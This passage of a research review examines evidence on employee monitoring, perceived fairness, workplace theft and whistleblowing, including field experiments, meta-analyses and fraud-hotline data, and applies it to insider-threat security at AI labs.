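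The abstract of the published version of *Cleaning House* lists fairness as a possible reason for the higher productivity. Honest waiters may have been glad that colleagues could no longer get away with stealing. Monitoring might therefore increase some people's loyalty while offending others.

In an earlier experiment, Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied the rate of checks at call centres where employees asked for donations by phone and could report pledges that nobody had made. When checks became rarer, some employees made up more pledges, but many did not. In the formula from the theory section, the first group had refrained because of pF, the expected penalty, while the others seem to have had a large enough m, the inner cost of betrayal, to stay honest without it. Employees' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them.

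### Theft after a pay cut

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, varied what employees were told about a pay cut and left monitoring unchanged. An American manufacturer had lost two big contracts and cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg randomly chose which of these plants would get a full explanation. A third plant, where pay stayed the same, was the comparison.

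At one plant, the company president spent 90 minutes with the workers, showed them charts of the company's cash flow, apologised repeatedly and took questions for about an hour. "Will it hurt? Of course!" the president said, adding that everyone at the plant would take the same cut. At the other plant, a vice-president spoke for about 15 minutes, gave the lost contracts as the reason and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

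Staff from headquarters, who didn't know what Greenberg was testing, counted the stock each week. During the pay cut, the share of stock unaccounted for averaged 8.9 per cent at the plant with the thin explanation, 5.7 per cent at the plant with the full one and 3.7 per cent at the plant where pay hadn't changed. The three plants did not differ significantly in the ten weeks before the cut or the ten weeks after it. If their losses would otherwise have stayed similar, the full explanation prevented about 60 per cent of the extra losses. Twelve of the 52 workers who got the thin explanation quit during the cut, compared with one person at the other two plants combined.

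Workers who got the full explanation rated their pay as no less fair than before, but losses at their plant still rose, so a manager who relied on the questionnaires would have missed the increase.

The main weakness is that Greenberg had only one plant for each condition. Weekly stock counts make the figure for each plant more precise, but they can't rule out that some other difference between the plants mattered. The explanations also differed in several ways at once, including how much information workers got, how sorry the speaker sounded and how senior they were. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, points to a different aspect of fairness, procedural justice, which helped to explain how much theft employees saw around them. Interactional justice, which covers respect and explanation, did not.

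Greenberg couldn't tell whether the workers wanted the stolen items or wanted to hurt the company. *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut* (Coviello, Deserranno and Persico, 2020) found evidence of the second motive at a US sales call centre. The company cut pay by raising sales targets. Some workers quit, while others generated unusually high customer refunds, which cost both the workers and the company money. The company believed these workers were selling the wrong items on purpose. People willing to lose money to harm their employer are a serious concern for a lab worried about sabotage, because they don't need to profit from it.

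### Factory workers behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across the whole floor. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the production lines without telling their co-workers about the research. They learned that operators had found faster ways of working than the official ones and hid them from managers. When a manager approached, a lookout signaled and everyone switched back to the official method.

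Bernstein then randomly chose two of about 16 production lines and had a curtain hung around each for five months. An operator had suggested the curtains. The table shows how many defect-free devices the lines produced per hour.

| Lines | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained, day shift | 220 | 233 |
| Other lines, day shift | 219 | 215 |
| Curtained, night shift | 212 | 247 |
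| Other lines, night shift | 219 | 221 |

Across both shifts, output on the curtained lines rose by about 25 devices an hour, or almost 12 per cent, relative to the other lines. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimate fell to around 7 per cent. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines had curtains. The night shift improved even though it thought the curtains were there for the day shift, which makes it less likely that people worked harder just because researchers were paying attention to them.

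Operators working behind the curtains learned one another's jobs and tried 16 new ideas in the first week. On one line, they copied down English error messages they couldn't read and had an engineering manager translate them so they could fix simple faults themselves. Outsiders also interrupted them less.

Managers could still see the workers' results, because they could walk inside the curtains and the factory's computers counted output and defects in real time. The operators needed privacy mostly from people who happened to be passing. The curtains didn't make them more honest with management, though. They moved the whiteboard that showed hourly production outside the curtain and kept adjusting its figures so that the line seemed to hit its targets smoothly. Managers had accurate figures only because the computers recorded them separately.

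A lab could make a similar distinction between recording who opens the model weights, which is like the factory's output counter, and having a manager read a team's half-finished arguments on Slack, which is more like a visitor walking past the line. The curtain experiment is a reason to limit the second kind of monitoring, but not to stop recording access to the weights.

### Hand-washing with and without badges

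*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed monitored staff for much longer. Nurses and other caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals wore badges that recorded when they used hand-sanitiser dispensers. The units started using the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the badges' effect from general trends in hygiene.

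Use of hospital hand-washing dispensers rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed when monitoring began, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, a research summary. Use by workers without monitoring badges didn't change. Monitored staff used the dispensers more and more until the twentieth month, then slowly less. After three years, their use was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above where it had been before. Units whose staff already took hand-washing seriously improved more than the others, which suggests that monitoring can strengthen a shared norm as well as displace one.

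Nine units later stopped tracking individuals but kept counting dispenser use, which fell to 28.4 times a day, compared with 35 before the badges arrived. The researchers attribute this to crowding out, the process Frey described. In their account, the badges gave staff an outside reason to clean their hands, and when that reason disappeared, staff's own motivation was weaker than before.

Those nine units were not chosen at random, however. Managers who had lost interest in hygiene may have been more likely to drop the monitoring, and their staff might have become careless even if it had continued. The drop below the starting level is therefore weaker evidence than the rise when monitoring began, but it is one of the few signs from a real workplace that monitoring can do lasting harm to motivation.

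### Why the laboratory and the workplace disagree

In the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, people who expected surveillance cheated more, but in other studies, waiters and nurses behaved better when their employers started monitoring them. The studies differ in many ways, and only some of the possible explanations can be tested with the data.

Changes in staff can't explain the restaurant result, because the same people stole less after the restaurants installed the software. People who take restaurant jobs may still respond to monitoring differently from people who volunteer for experiments, and none of these studies compared the two groups.

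The length of observation doesn't explain the disagreement either. If resentment came first and discipline later, nurses would have washed their hands less at first, but their handwashing improved immediately. Length matters more for judging whether the benefits last. Pierce and colleagues tracked theft for only about twenty weeks after the software arrived. Staats and colleagues would have missed the decline if they had stopped after a year and a half.

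The type of offence probably explains part of the difference. The restaurant software looked for six kinds of theft, and Pierce and colleagues could measure only those. A waiter who stopped pocketing cash could have started taking steaks home. Thiel and colleagues' survey covered a much wider range of behaviour, including long breaks and deliberately slow work. Monitoring could reduce the offence it targets and increase others. The higher restaurant sales suggest that waiters didn't start slacking off, but slacking would have cost them tips.

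Waiters and nurses also knew what the rule was. Everyone understands that pocketing a customer's payment is theft, and most restaurant managers told staff that the software was looking for it. None of the workplace studies compared a clear rule with a vague one, so they can't show how much clarity mattered. A clear rule can't be essential for improving behavior, because Burbano and Chiles's gig workers behaved better after being warned only that someone might monitor them.

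The consequences of getting caught may matter most. A waiter could be fired and a nurse could have an awkward talk with a supervisor, while participants in Thiel and colleagues' experiment apparently faced no penalty. Monitoring probably reduces a common offence when staff know the rule and want to keep their jobs. The experiment is more useful as a warning about misconduct that the monitoring doesn't cover.

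### From restaurants to AI labs

Restaurant theft was common. The software found it in about 13 per cent of servers' weekly records, even though it was designed to miss a lot. The detector from the earlier example catches 90 per cent of thieves and flags 1 per cent of innocent people. If 13 per cent of a workforce stole, about 93 per cent of the people it flagged would be guilty. At the lab with two thieves among 5,000 staff, only 3.5 per cent of the people it flagged were guilty. A lab's security team therefore can't assume, as restaurant managers safely could, that an alert is probably correct.

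The restaurants also risked little by responding gently. A manager who mentioned the software and waited for the thefts to stop might lose another $50, while a lab that waited could lose its model weights permanently. A recruited spy who hears about new monitoring also has time, and a foreign government's help, to find a method that it doesn't cover. The 22 per cent fall in restaurant theft therefore can't be used to predict how much monitoring would reduce espionage.

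These studies are more useful for everyday carelessness. Locking a screen or refusing to hold a secure door open for a stranger is like washing your hands, in that the occasions come up many times a day, everyone knows the rule, and following it is a minor nuisance. The hospital results suggest that monitoring such habits would work well at first but need continued attention from managers. A lab should think carefully before starting a scheme that it may later drop.

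Greenberg's lesson should apply beyond pay cuts, since a lab can also disappoint people by cancelling a project, restricting someone's access or giving their computing resources to another team. The ByteDance intern's reported grievance was about how the company shared out computing resources. Explaining such a decision properly takes an hour or two of a senior person's time. A lab should also be careful about making staff compete with one another. In a call-centre experiment with more than 80 workers, paying people according to how they ranked against co-workers raised productivity but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues (*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*).

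It is hard to say how much monitoring would damage creative work. Bernstein's operators were assembling devices, though much of their improvement came from trying out new ideas. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research review, cites studies linking surveillance to lower creativity and worse problem-solving, and evidence that job candidates may be less likely to accept an offer from a company that monitors its staff heavily. Bernstein's factory could leave its operators alone because it counted their output every hour. A lab can't measure a researcher's progress that way, so its managers may be more tempted to watch how people work.

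If they do, researchers may find their own ways to get privacy. Bernstein argues that groups use codes and signals when they have no walls or curtains. At a lab, researchers could move their conversations to private phones, where the security team wouldn't see them. They might also start protecting one another. The lookouts at the factory were often junior supervisors, who saw warning the line about managers as part of their job. Researchers who have learned to cover for each other this way probably won't tell the security team when a teammate does something suspicious.

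## Surveys and meta-analyses: monitoring, fairness and misconduct at work

Each field study covered one factory, a few restaurant chains or a group of hospitals, any of which may have been unusual. A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question, so one unusual workplace affects the result less. Two teams that did meta-analyses of electronic performance monitoring found that monitored people are more stressed and, on average, work no better, and one of the teams also looked at misconduct.

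Most of these results are correlations. A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two things go together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. As a rule of thumb, Colquitt and colleagues call 0.10 weak, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 strong.

### Satisfaction, stress and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. The table gives the average correlation of monitoring with each outcome. The confidence interval is the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well.

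| Outcome | Samples | People | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The performance result is the clearest of the four, because even the most favourable end of its interval is only a tiny gain. This weakens the usual business case for monitoring, but it matters less to a lab, which monitors people to stop theft and would presumably do so even with no gain in output.

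Some individual studies find a benefit. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) used data collected from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring was associated with better performance whether its purpose was to develop staff or to prevent bad conduct, partly because monitored staff had more confidence in their abilities. In call centres, *The Invisible Eye?* found better call quality when assessments came closer together. The average effect can be near zero even if monitoring helps in some workplaces, and adding 223 people would barely change an average drawn from more than 9,000.

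The link between monitoring and stress depended on where the study took place. The correlation was 0.16 in real workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories, probably because laboratory participants, such as students who make paper planes under observation for an hour, have no job to worry about. The experiments described earlier may therefore understate how much stress monitoring causes.

Monitoring also looked much more stressful when the system gave employees feedback (0.27, compared with −0.02 without it). The difference may have more to do with the setting than with the feedback, because every study of stress without feedback took place in a laboratory, and three of the four with feedback took place at work. It therefore may not mean that security software at AI labs, which usually runs silently until something sets off an alert, is less stressful.

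These averages come mostly from call centres and laboratories, and half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Siegel and colleagues also left out research on monitoring hand hygiene in hospitals because it concerns a single, well-defined behaviour. Such monitoring worked well in the study by Staats and colleagues, which is probably still a better guide to simple security habits than these averages.

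### How much misconduct is 0.09?

Siegel and colleagues found that monitored employees misbehaved slightly more. They had not planned to study misconduct and added it at a reviewer's suggestion. The studies relied on employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers, and the misconduct included browsing the web during working hours.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. The correlation between monitoring and misconduct is 0.09, which gives 0.0081 when squared. Less than 1 per cent of the variation in misconduct between employees therefore goes with differences in whether, or how closely, their employers monitor them.

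Another way to picture the result is to rank 1,000 monitored and 1,000 unmonitored employees together by how much they misbehave and split the list in the middle. If monitoring made no difference, the worse half would contain 500 people from each group. A correlation of 0.09 shifts each group's share by half that amount, 4.5 percentage points, so the worse half contains 545 monitored people and 455 unmonitored ones. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the split would be 510 to 490 or 580 to 420. People in the worse half may have done nothing more serious than take long lunches.

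The correlation between monitoring and misbehavior also varies widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16. If they follow a bell curve, about three in ten are below zero, meaning monitored people in those settings misbehave less. One of the more precise samples showed a strong relationship in that direction.

### Why it doesn't prove that monitoring causes misconduct

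Siegel and colleagues see their result as support for Frey's account of how employees respond to distrust. But as with the survey by Thiel and colleagues, troubled employers may monitor more, which could produce the whole correlation even if monitoring had no effect on anyone.

Suppose a group of well-run companies and a group of troubled ones have equal numbers of staff. Whether or not they are monitored, 20 per cent of staff misbehave in the well-run companies and 40 per cent in the troubled ones. The well-run companies monitor 30 per cent of their staff, and the troubled ones monitor 70 per cent. Across both groups, 34 per cent of monitored employees misbehave (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40), compared with 26 per cent of unmonitored employees. The correlation between monitoring and misbehaviour is about 0.09, the same as in the meta-analysis.

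The correlation could appear even if monitoring reduced misconduct. If monitoring in this example cut misconduct by a tenth, about 31 per cent of monitored staff would misbehave. That rate would still be higher than the unmonitored group's, so a survey would make monitoring look harmful.

Researchers can't easily correct for this because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, nobody has studied how organisations decide to introduce monitoring. In many of the surveys, employees reported how closely their employer monitored them, and someone who already resents the company may notice more cameras and admit to more misconduct.

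Random assignment avoids these problems, but experiments on monitoring and cheating have produced conflicting results, and the misconduct average includes only one laboratory study. That average also includes work by Thiel and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent check on their claim that surveillance encourages cheating.

### What makes monitoring seem fair

The other meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), examined which features of monitoring affect how people feel about it. It covered 94 samples and 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring was associated with more stress, whatever its form. Attitudes were better where employers monitored more openly and less invasively.

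A smaller, earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), breaks down the fairness and privacy results in detail. It combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people and found slightly better performance on assigned tasks (0.11), but that finding evidently did not hold up once the team had more data. The fairness figures could shift in the same way, so their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

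| Comparison | Perceived fairness | Felt invasion of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring compared with none | −0.04 (could be chance) | 0.34 |
| More openness about the monitoring | 0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| More invasive monitoring overall | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| More ways of monitoring each person | −0.04 (could be chance) | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| More control for employees over how and when it happens | 0.26 | −0.15 |

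Monitored people felt they had less privacy, but on average they did not find their employer's conduct less fair. Ravid and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations between monitoring and perceived fairness lie between −0.25 and 0.18. Some programmes therefore seem fairer to staff than no monitoring, perhaps for the same reason that honest waiters may have welcomed the theft software.

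Openness about monitoring was associated with greater fairness but did little for privacy. This makes sense because engineers who have been told that the security team can read their messages still can't message privately. A lab that wants to intrude less has to collect less data or let fewer people see it.

Employees' control over the monitoring had the strongest link with fairness, which fits the experiment in which Alge gave temporary workers some input. Labs can give staff only limited control, since they can't let them choose when to log access to the model weights. But they could let people make personal calls and see a doctor online on a device that the security team doesn't monitor.

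An employer's stated reason for monitoring may also matter. Attitudes were worse when the purpose was to appraise performance, prevent losses or raise profits (−0.20), and very slightly better when it was safety or administration (0.05). Insider threat monitoring could fall into either group, because it prevents losses for the company, but a stolen model could also hurt people outside it. A lab may be tempted to mention only safety. However, the safety figure comes from just three samples, and staff who later saw a colleague questioned about a leak to the press would probably stop believing that explanation.

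### Fairness, trust and misconduct

Misconduct correlates more strongly with feeling unfairly treated than with being monitored. The table shows the average correlations Colquitt and colleagues found for each kind of fairness, with interactional justice split into its two parts. "Helping" covers useful things employees do beyond their formal duties.

| Kind of fairness | Misconduct | Trust in supervisor | Trust in organisation | Helping |
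|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural (how decisions are made) | −0.23 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Distributive (outcomes) | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Interpersonal (respect) | −0.20 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Informational (honest explanation) | −0.23 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

A correlation of −0.23 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in misconduct, more than six times as much as for monitoring. If we split 2,000 employees as before, but by whether they find their employer's procedures fair, the half with more misconduct would contain 615 people who don't find them fair and 385 who do. The comparison with monitoring is rough because the two meta-analyses used different studies and measures. Still, asking staff whether the company treats them fairly would help a security team predict misconduct more than asking whether it monitors them.

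The four kinds of fairness have nearly the same correlation with misconduct, so a lab can't use these figures to decide which one to improve first. The four kinds also tend to occur together. For example, respect and honest explanation correlate at 0.64, and managers who are rude to their staff probably also explain little to them.

All four are much more closely related to trust than to misconduct. A lab that runs a clumsy investigation can therefore expect to lose employees' trust long before it drives any of them to steal, though surveys of reporting are a better way to measure the effects of that loss.

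Trust in a supervisor correlated at 0.61 with the fairness of that supervisor's own procedures, but at only 0.41 with the fairness of the organisation's procedures. If the same applies to a security team, a well-written company policy won't be enough to earn staff's trust, and the team's members will also have to treat people fairly themselves.

As with monitoring, the correlations could reflect causation in either direction. Unfair treatment may provoke theft, but a thief also has a reason to decide that the employer deserved it. Greenberg's pay-cut study is stronger evidence that unfairness comes first, because he chose which plant got the better explanation. Liang, Nishioka and colleagues describe the link between mistreatment by leaders and employees' misconduct as robust, and offer competing explanations for it: employees may be retaliating, or they may feel moral outrage and want to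 punish a wrong.

Anger seems to matter much more than lost loyalty in Colquitt and colleagues' statistical models, where the coefficient is 0.45 for negative feelings and 0.08 for the quality of an employee's relationship with the employer. A lab might therefore prevent more harm by dealing quickly with someone who is furious about a suspension than by running a general campaign to build loyalty.

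Ethical Systems, citing work by Jensen and Raver, reports that giving employees more freedom to manage themselves tends to increase trust and reduce misconduct, but that these benefits are unlikely if the employer also monitors them. AI labs give researchers a great deal of freedom, so they may lose more from surveillance than a call centre would.

### Computer abuse

Research on information security is closer to a lab's concerns because it deals with computer abuse, in which staff misuse their employer's systems and data. Posey, Bennett and colleagues surveyed 439 people working in banking, finance and insurance for *When computer monitoring backfires* (2011). Like AI labs, these industries hold valuable data and have good reasons to monitor staff.

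Posey and colleagues propose that when monitoring invades employees' privacy, the company's procedures seem unfair, which makes outcomes seem unfair too, and that both feelings lead to computer abuse. The survey answers fitted most of this chain. Employees under more monitoring reported more computer abuse but not more antisocial behaviour in general.

The pattern is puzzling if monitoring deters the offence it targets and pushes people towards others, as it might have done in the restaurants, because computer monitoring should then go with less computer abuse and more of the other offences. One explanation is reactance, and another is that banks with more computer abuse buy more computer monitoring. Posey and colleagues conclude that monitoring increased abuse, but a survey cannot establish that.

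Two of the same researchers, Paul Benjamin Lowry and Clay Posey, and their colleagues later studied what happens when a company tightens its security rules. Their 2015 survey of 553 working professionals found less retaliatory computer abuse among people who trusted their organisation, and more trust among those who had received an adequate explanation of the new rules. Security training was also associated with less abuse. A lab can explain its rules and train its staff without giving up any monitoring. The survey can't rule out that employees who already trust their organisation find explanations more convincing.

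Robert Willison and colleagues studied what criminologists call neutralisation, the excuses people make to themselves before they break a rule, such as "nobody will get hurt" or "the company owes me this". In the formula from the theory section, a good excuse lowers m, the inner cost of betrayal, before the theft takes place. The researchers gave employees made-up scenarios and asked what they would do. Employees were more inclined towards computer abuse when the scenario involved an unfair procedure, and the strength of that effect depended on the available excuses and how certain punishment seemed.

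The scenarios measured intentions, so they may overstate what people would actually do, as Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' questionnaires did. Questionnaires about past acts can understate misconduct, because some people who have copied confidential files will not admit it to a researcher. Neither method is likely to get truthful answers from a recruited spy, who has a strong reason to answer like a contented employee.

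Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have tried to link fair treatment to insider incidents. In 2016 Andrew Moore and colleagues examined three incidents and surveyed organisations about their staff and the insider misbehaviour they had seen. Misbehaviour was less frequent where employees felt that the organisation valued their work and cared about their well-being. The team recommended such "positive incentives", which also include engaging work and good relations with colleagues, to complement monitoring and punishment.

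Three incidents are too few to generalise from, and a survey of organisations can't show whether the employees who caused the incidents were the ones who felt unsupported. A serious incident may also make an organisation a worse place to work. However, differences in reporting probably bias the survey against CERT's finding. Employees who feel supported should be more willing to report what they see, so a supportive organisation would hear about a larger share of its incidents and look worse in a survey than it is.

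## Research on whistleblowing: who reports, and what stops them

An employee who sees something wrong at an AI lab can report a colleague to the security team, complain to the board about management, or go to someone outside, such as a regulator or a journalist. Monitoring probably affects these choices differently. A researcher who reports a teammate for copying model weights is helping the people who read the monitoring logs, but one who tells the board that a director hid a failed safety test has to worry that the director can get those logs. Emailing the test results to a journalist is what the software is designed to detect. Evidence about one kind of report may therefore be of little use for understanding the others, but many researchers measure two of them together.

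### Tips and monitoring in fraud cases

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys them about people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The table shows some of the ways employers first learned of the fraud and how long it had typically lasted by then.

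| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, but only 55 per cent of those tips came from employees. Most of the rest came from customers and vendors, who are unlikely to see an engineer copying files, so a lab shouldn't expect its staff's tips to expose as large a share. Employees' tips exposed about 24 per cent of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), still nearly five times as many as the two kinds of monitoring together.

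Part of that gap exists because many of the companies had little monitoring. In the United States and Canada, 49 per cent of the victims proactively analysed their data for fraud, while 66 per cent had a hotline. Automated monitoring exposed 4 per cent of the frauds there, and tips exposed 36 per cent. If every company had used automated monitoring with the same success, its share might have doubled to about 8 per cent, still far below the share for tips.

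Monitoring found frauds sooner, perhaps because it catches simpler schemes. But even six months would be much too long for a lab to take to detect a theft, since a thief with the right access may need only a few days.

ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and counted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. Like the court records, the figures therefore omit undiscovered frauds, frauds that a control prevented and tips about innocent people. A lab can't calculate from this data what share of tips are correct, and it would need to know that before concluding that colleagues are more accurate than software.

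Fraud is also probably easier to catch through tips than model theft, because someone may notice the missing money, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

Managers committed 41 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's data, and owners or executives another 16 per cent, so many tipsters were probably accusing someone senior to them. Tipsters who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. Among those who did, 46 per cent used a web form, 34 per cent used email and 23 per cent telephoned a hotline. An employer can log web forms and email on a work computer, so the two most common ways of reporting are also among the easiest to trace.

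### What hotlines receive

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for them. These data are more useful than a questionnaire because they record what people did. But they cover only internal reports, and they combine complaints about colleagues with complaints about management.

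More than half of the reports (54.9 per cent) were about matters such as discrimination and harassment. Another 15.7 per cent were about illegal or unethical business practices, 11.8 per cent about the misuse of company assets and 8.1 per cent about workplace safety. Accounting problems made up 0.7 per cent, although they were the reason a 2002 US law required public companies to set up these systems.

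A lab might receive a manageable number of reports. According to NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025), more than 4,000 organisations with nearly 70 million employees received 2.15 million reports in 2024, or about three for every 100 employees. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 150 a year, though the true number could be lower because NAVEX left out customers with fewer than ten reports. If the mix resembled Stubben and Welch's, only about 18 of the 150 would concern the misuse of assets. If monitoring frightened people away from the hotline, the lab would mostly lose reports unrelated to spying, including harassment complaints.

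After accounting for other differences between companies, Stubben and Welch also found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they compare a company with many reports to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table.

The researchers favour the explanation that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it reaches a court. Another possibility is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case the reports themselves may have prevented little. Either way, a lab shouldn't take an absence of hotline reports as a good sign.

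A company can also have a hotline that doesn't work in practice. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes notes that regulators set up their own hotlines partly because they feared companies would ignore complaints, and that little is known beyond anecdotes about how well company hotlines work.

### What people say they would do

Most research on the causes of whistleblowing asks people to imagine a situation and say whether they would report it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, checked whether such answers are a good guide to behaviour, using a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples (18,781 people). The characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

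A study that finds a strong effect on intentions to report probably overstates the effect on actual reporting, because answering a questionnaire doesn't put anyone's income or work visa at risk. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) criticized researchers for repeating this concern but hardly testing it since the 2005 meta-analysis.

The same meta-analysis found, surprisingly, that people said they were more likely to report a colleague's wrongdoing the closer they were to that colleague. This is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's study of a phone factory, where workers covered for one another.

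Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason why some people who intend to report wrongdoing don't. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that context was probably the best predictor of who suffers retaliation. This is encouraging for labs, which can change how managers treat people who report more easily than they can hire braver staff.

Treviño and Weaver (2001), in *Organizational Justice and Ethics Program "Follow-Through"*, surveyed employees at four large corporations. They asked how fair the company was in general and whether it followed through on its ethics policy, for example by dealing with people who broke it. Employees who saw fairness and follow-through were more willing to report ethical problems to management. The finding covers only internal reports, which could be about anyone. Follow-through is a useful addition to the kinds of fairness discussed so far because it concerns what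 happens after a report.

*The influence of organizational justice on accountant whistleblowing* (Seifert, Sweeney and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 447 internal auditors and management accountants judged how likely an accountant would be to report financial statement fraud internally. The whistleblowing arrangements they considered differed in how fair the procedure, the treatment by superiors and the outcome were. All three kinds of fairness raised the judged likelihood of reporting.

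In Seifert's dissertation, *The influence of organizational justice on the perceived likelihood of whistle-blowing* (2006), a fair outcome meant that the wrongdoing stopped. When some parts of the process were fair and others unfair, participants thought a report more likely if the outcome was fair. Management accountants rated a report as more likely than auditors did only when superiors treated the whistleblower well. Seifert suggests that management accountants worried more about revenge because reporting fraud is part of an auditor's job but not theirs. Reporting wrongdoing isn't part of the job for most engineers at an AI lab either.

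Because Seifert and colleagues assigned the arrangements, their experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey. But their participants were estimating what an imaginary accountant would do, so the size of the effect is doubtful.

### Being identified

The research closest to the question of monitoring is about anonymity. Curtis and Taylor (2009), in *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, asked 122 auditors how likely they would be to report three kinds of misconduct within their firm. In some versions the report would be anonymous, in others the firm would know the auditor's identity but protect it, and in the rest the firm would disclose it. The auditors were significantly less willing to report when the firm would disclose their identity. Their willingness did not differ significantly between the anonymous and protected versions.

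The second result matters for labs because a monitored lab can't easily offer anonymity. If an engineer fills in an "anonymous" form on a company laptop, an administrator may be able to work out who sent it from the time and the device. In practice the lab can offer only protected identity. The auditors in Curtis and Taylor's experiment seemed to find that good enough, but they were told that the firm would protect them. Lab staff would have to believe their lab's promise, and they might not if the same security team runs the hotline and the leak investigations.

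A lab could make the promise more credible by letting staff report from personal devices to someone who has no access to the logs. But a manager who knows what the complaint says could still look up who recently opened the relevant file.

### Going outside

Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private people sue those who defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. Only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before they went to the regulator. They were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Some whistleblowers may therefore have had good reason to skip the internal channel.

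Only 30 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement. The researchers acknowledge the concern that rewards attract weak claims, though an honest person can also bring a weak case.

Another group of whistleblowers, those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), looks more patient. The SEC reported in 2021 that about three-quarters of them had first tried to raise their concerns internally, according to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*. Award recipients provided information that proved useful, so they may have had stronger evidence to show their employers. Both groups include only people who eventually reported externally, so neither figure shows how many employees reported internally and were satisfied, or gave up.

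In AI, much of what the public knows about outside disclosures comes from the press. AIWI's *Publications* lists a database of 22 cases at frontier AI companies, last updated in March 2026. Six of the cases name the insider, and AIWI says that the other 16 people spoke anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. These cases show that monitoring hasn't stopped all lab staff from talking, but they can't show that staff prefer journalists, because such a database will miss anyone who told a regulator in confidence.

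### Surveillance and lawful speech

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect concerns government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, that showed how widely the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet data. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations. Views had been rising, but they dropped suddenly, by about 20 per cent according to press reports, and then continued to fall. Reading about al-Qaeda in an encyclopedia is legal, so some people seem to have given up something they had every right to do.

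This study's timing is a weakness. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same drop, but the bombing wouldn't have drawn extra readers to those. The estimate also rests on trend lines through roughly 16 monthly totals on each side of the revelations, which a couple of unusual months can tilt.

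Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), a communication researcher, ran an experiment with about 250 internet users. Some of them first read reminders that the NSA monitors what people do online. Everyone then saw a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State and said how willing they would be to respond to it. The reminders mainly reduced willingness to respond among people who thought the surveillance was justified and who also believed that most Americans disagreed with their opinion.

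This study also measured intention, and the post it asked about was fictional. The finding depends on a particular combination of beliefs, and such patterns arise by chance more easily than a simple difference between two groups. If the finding holds, monitoring at labs could silence an employee who accepts the need for it, has doubts about a model, and thinks everyone else wants to release the model. A survey about the monitoring would miss this effect because the employee would report being satisfied with it.

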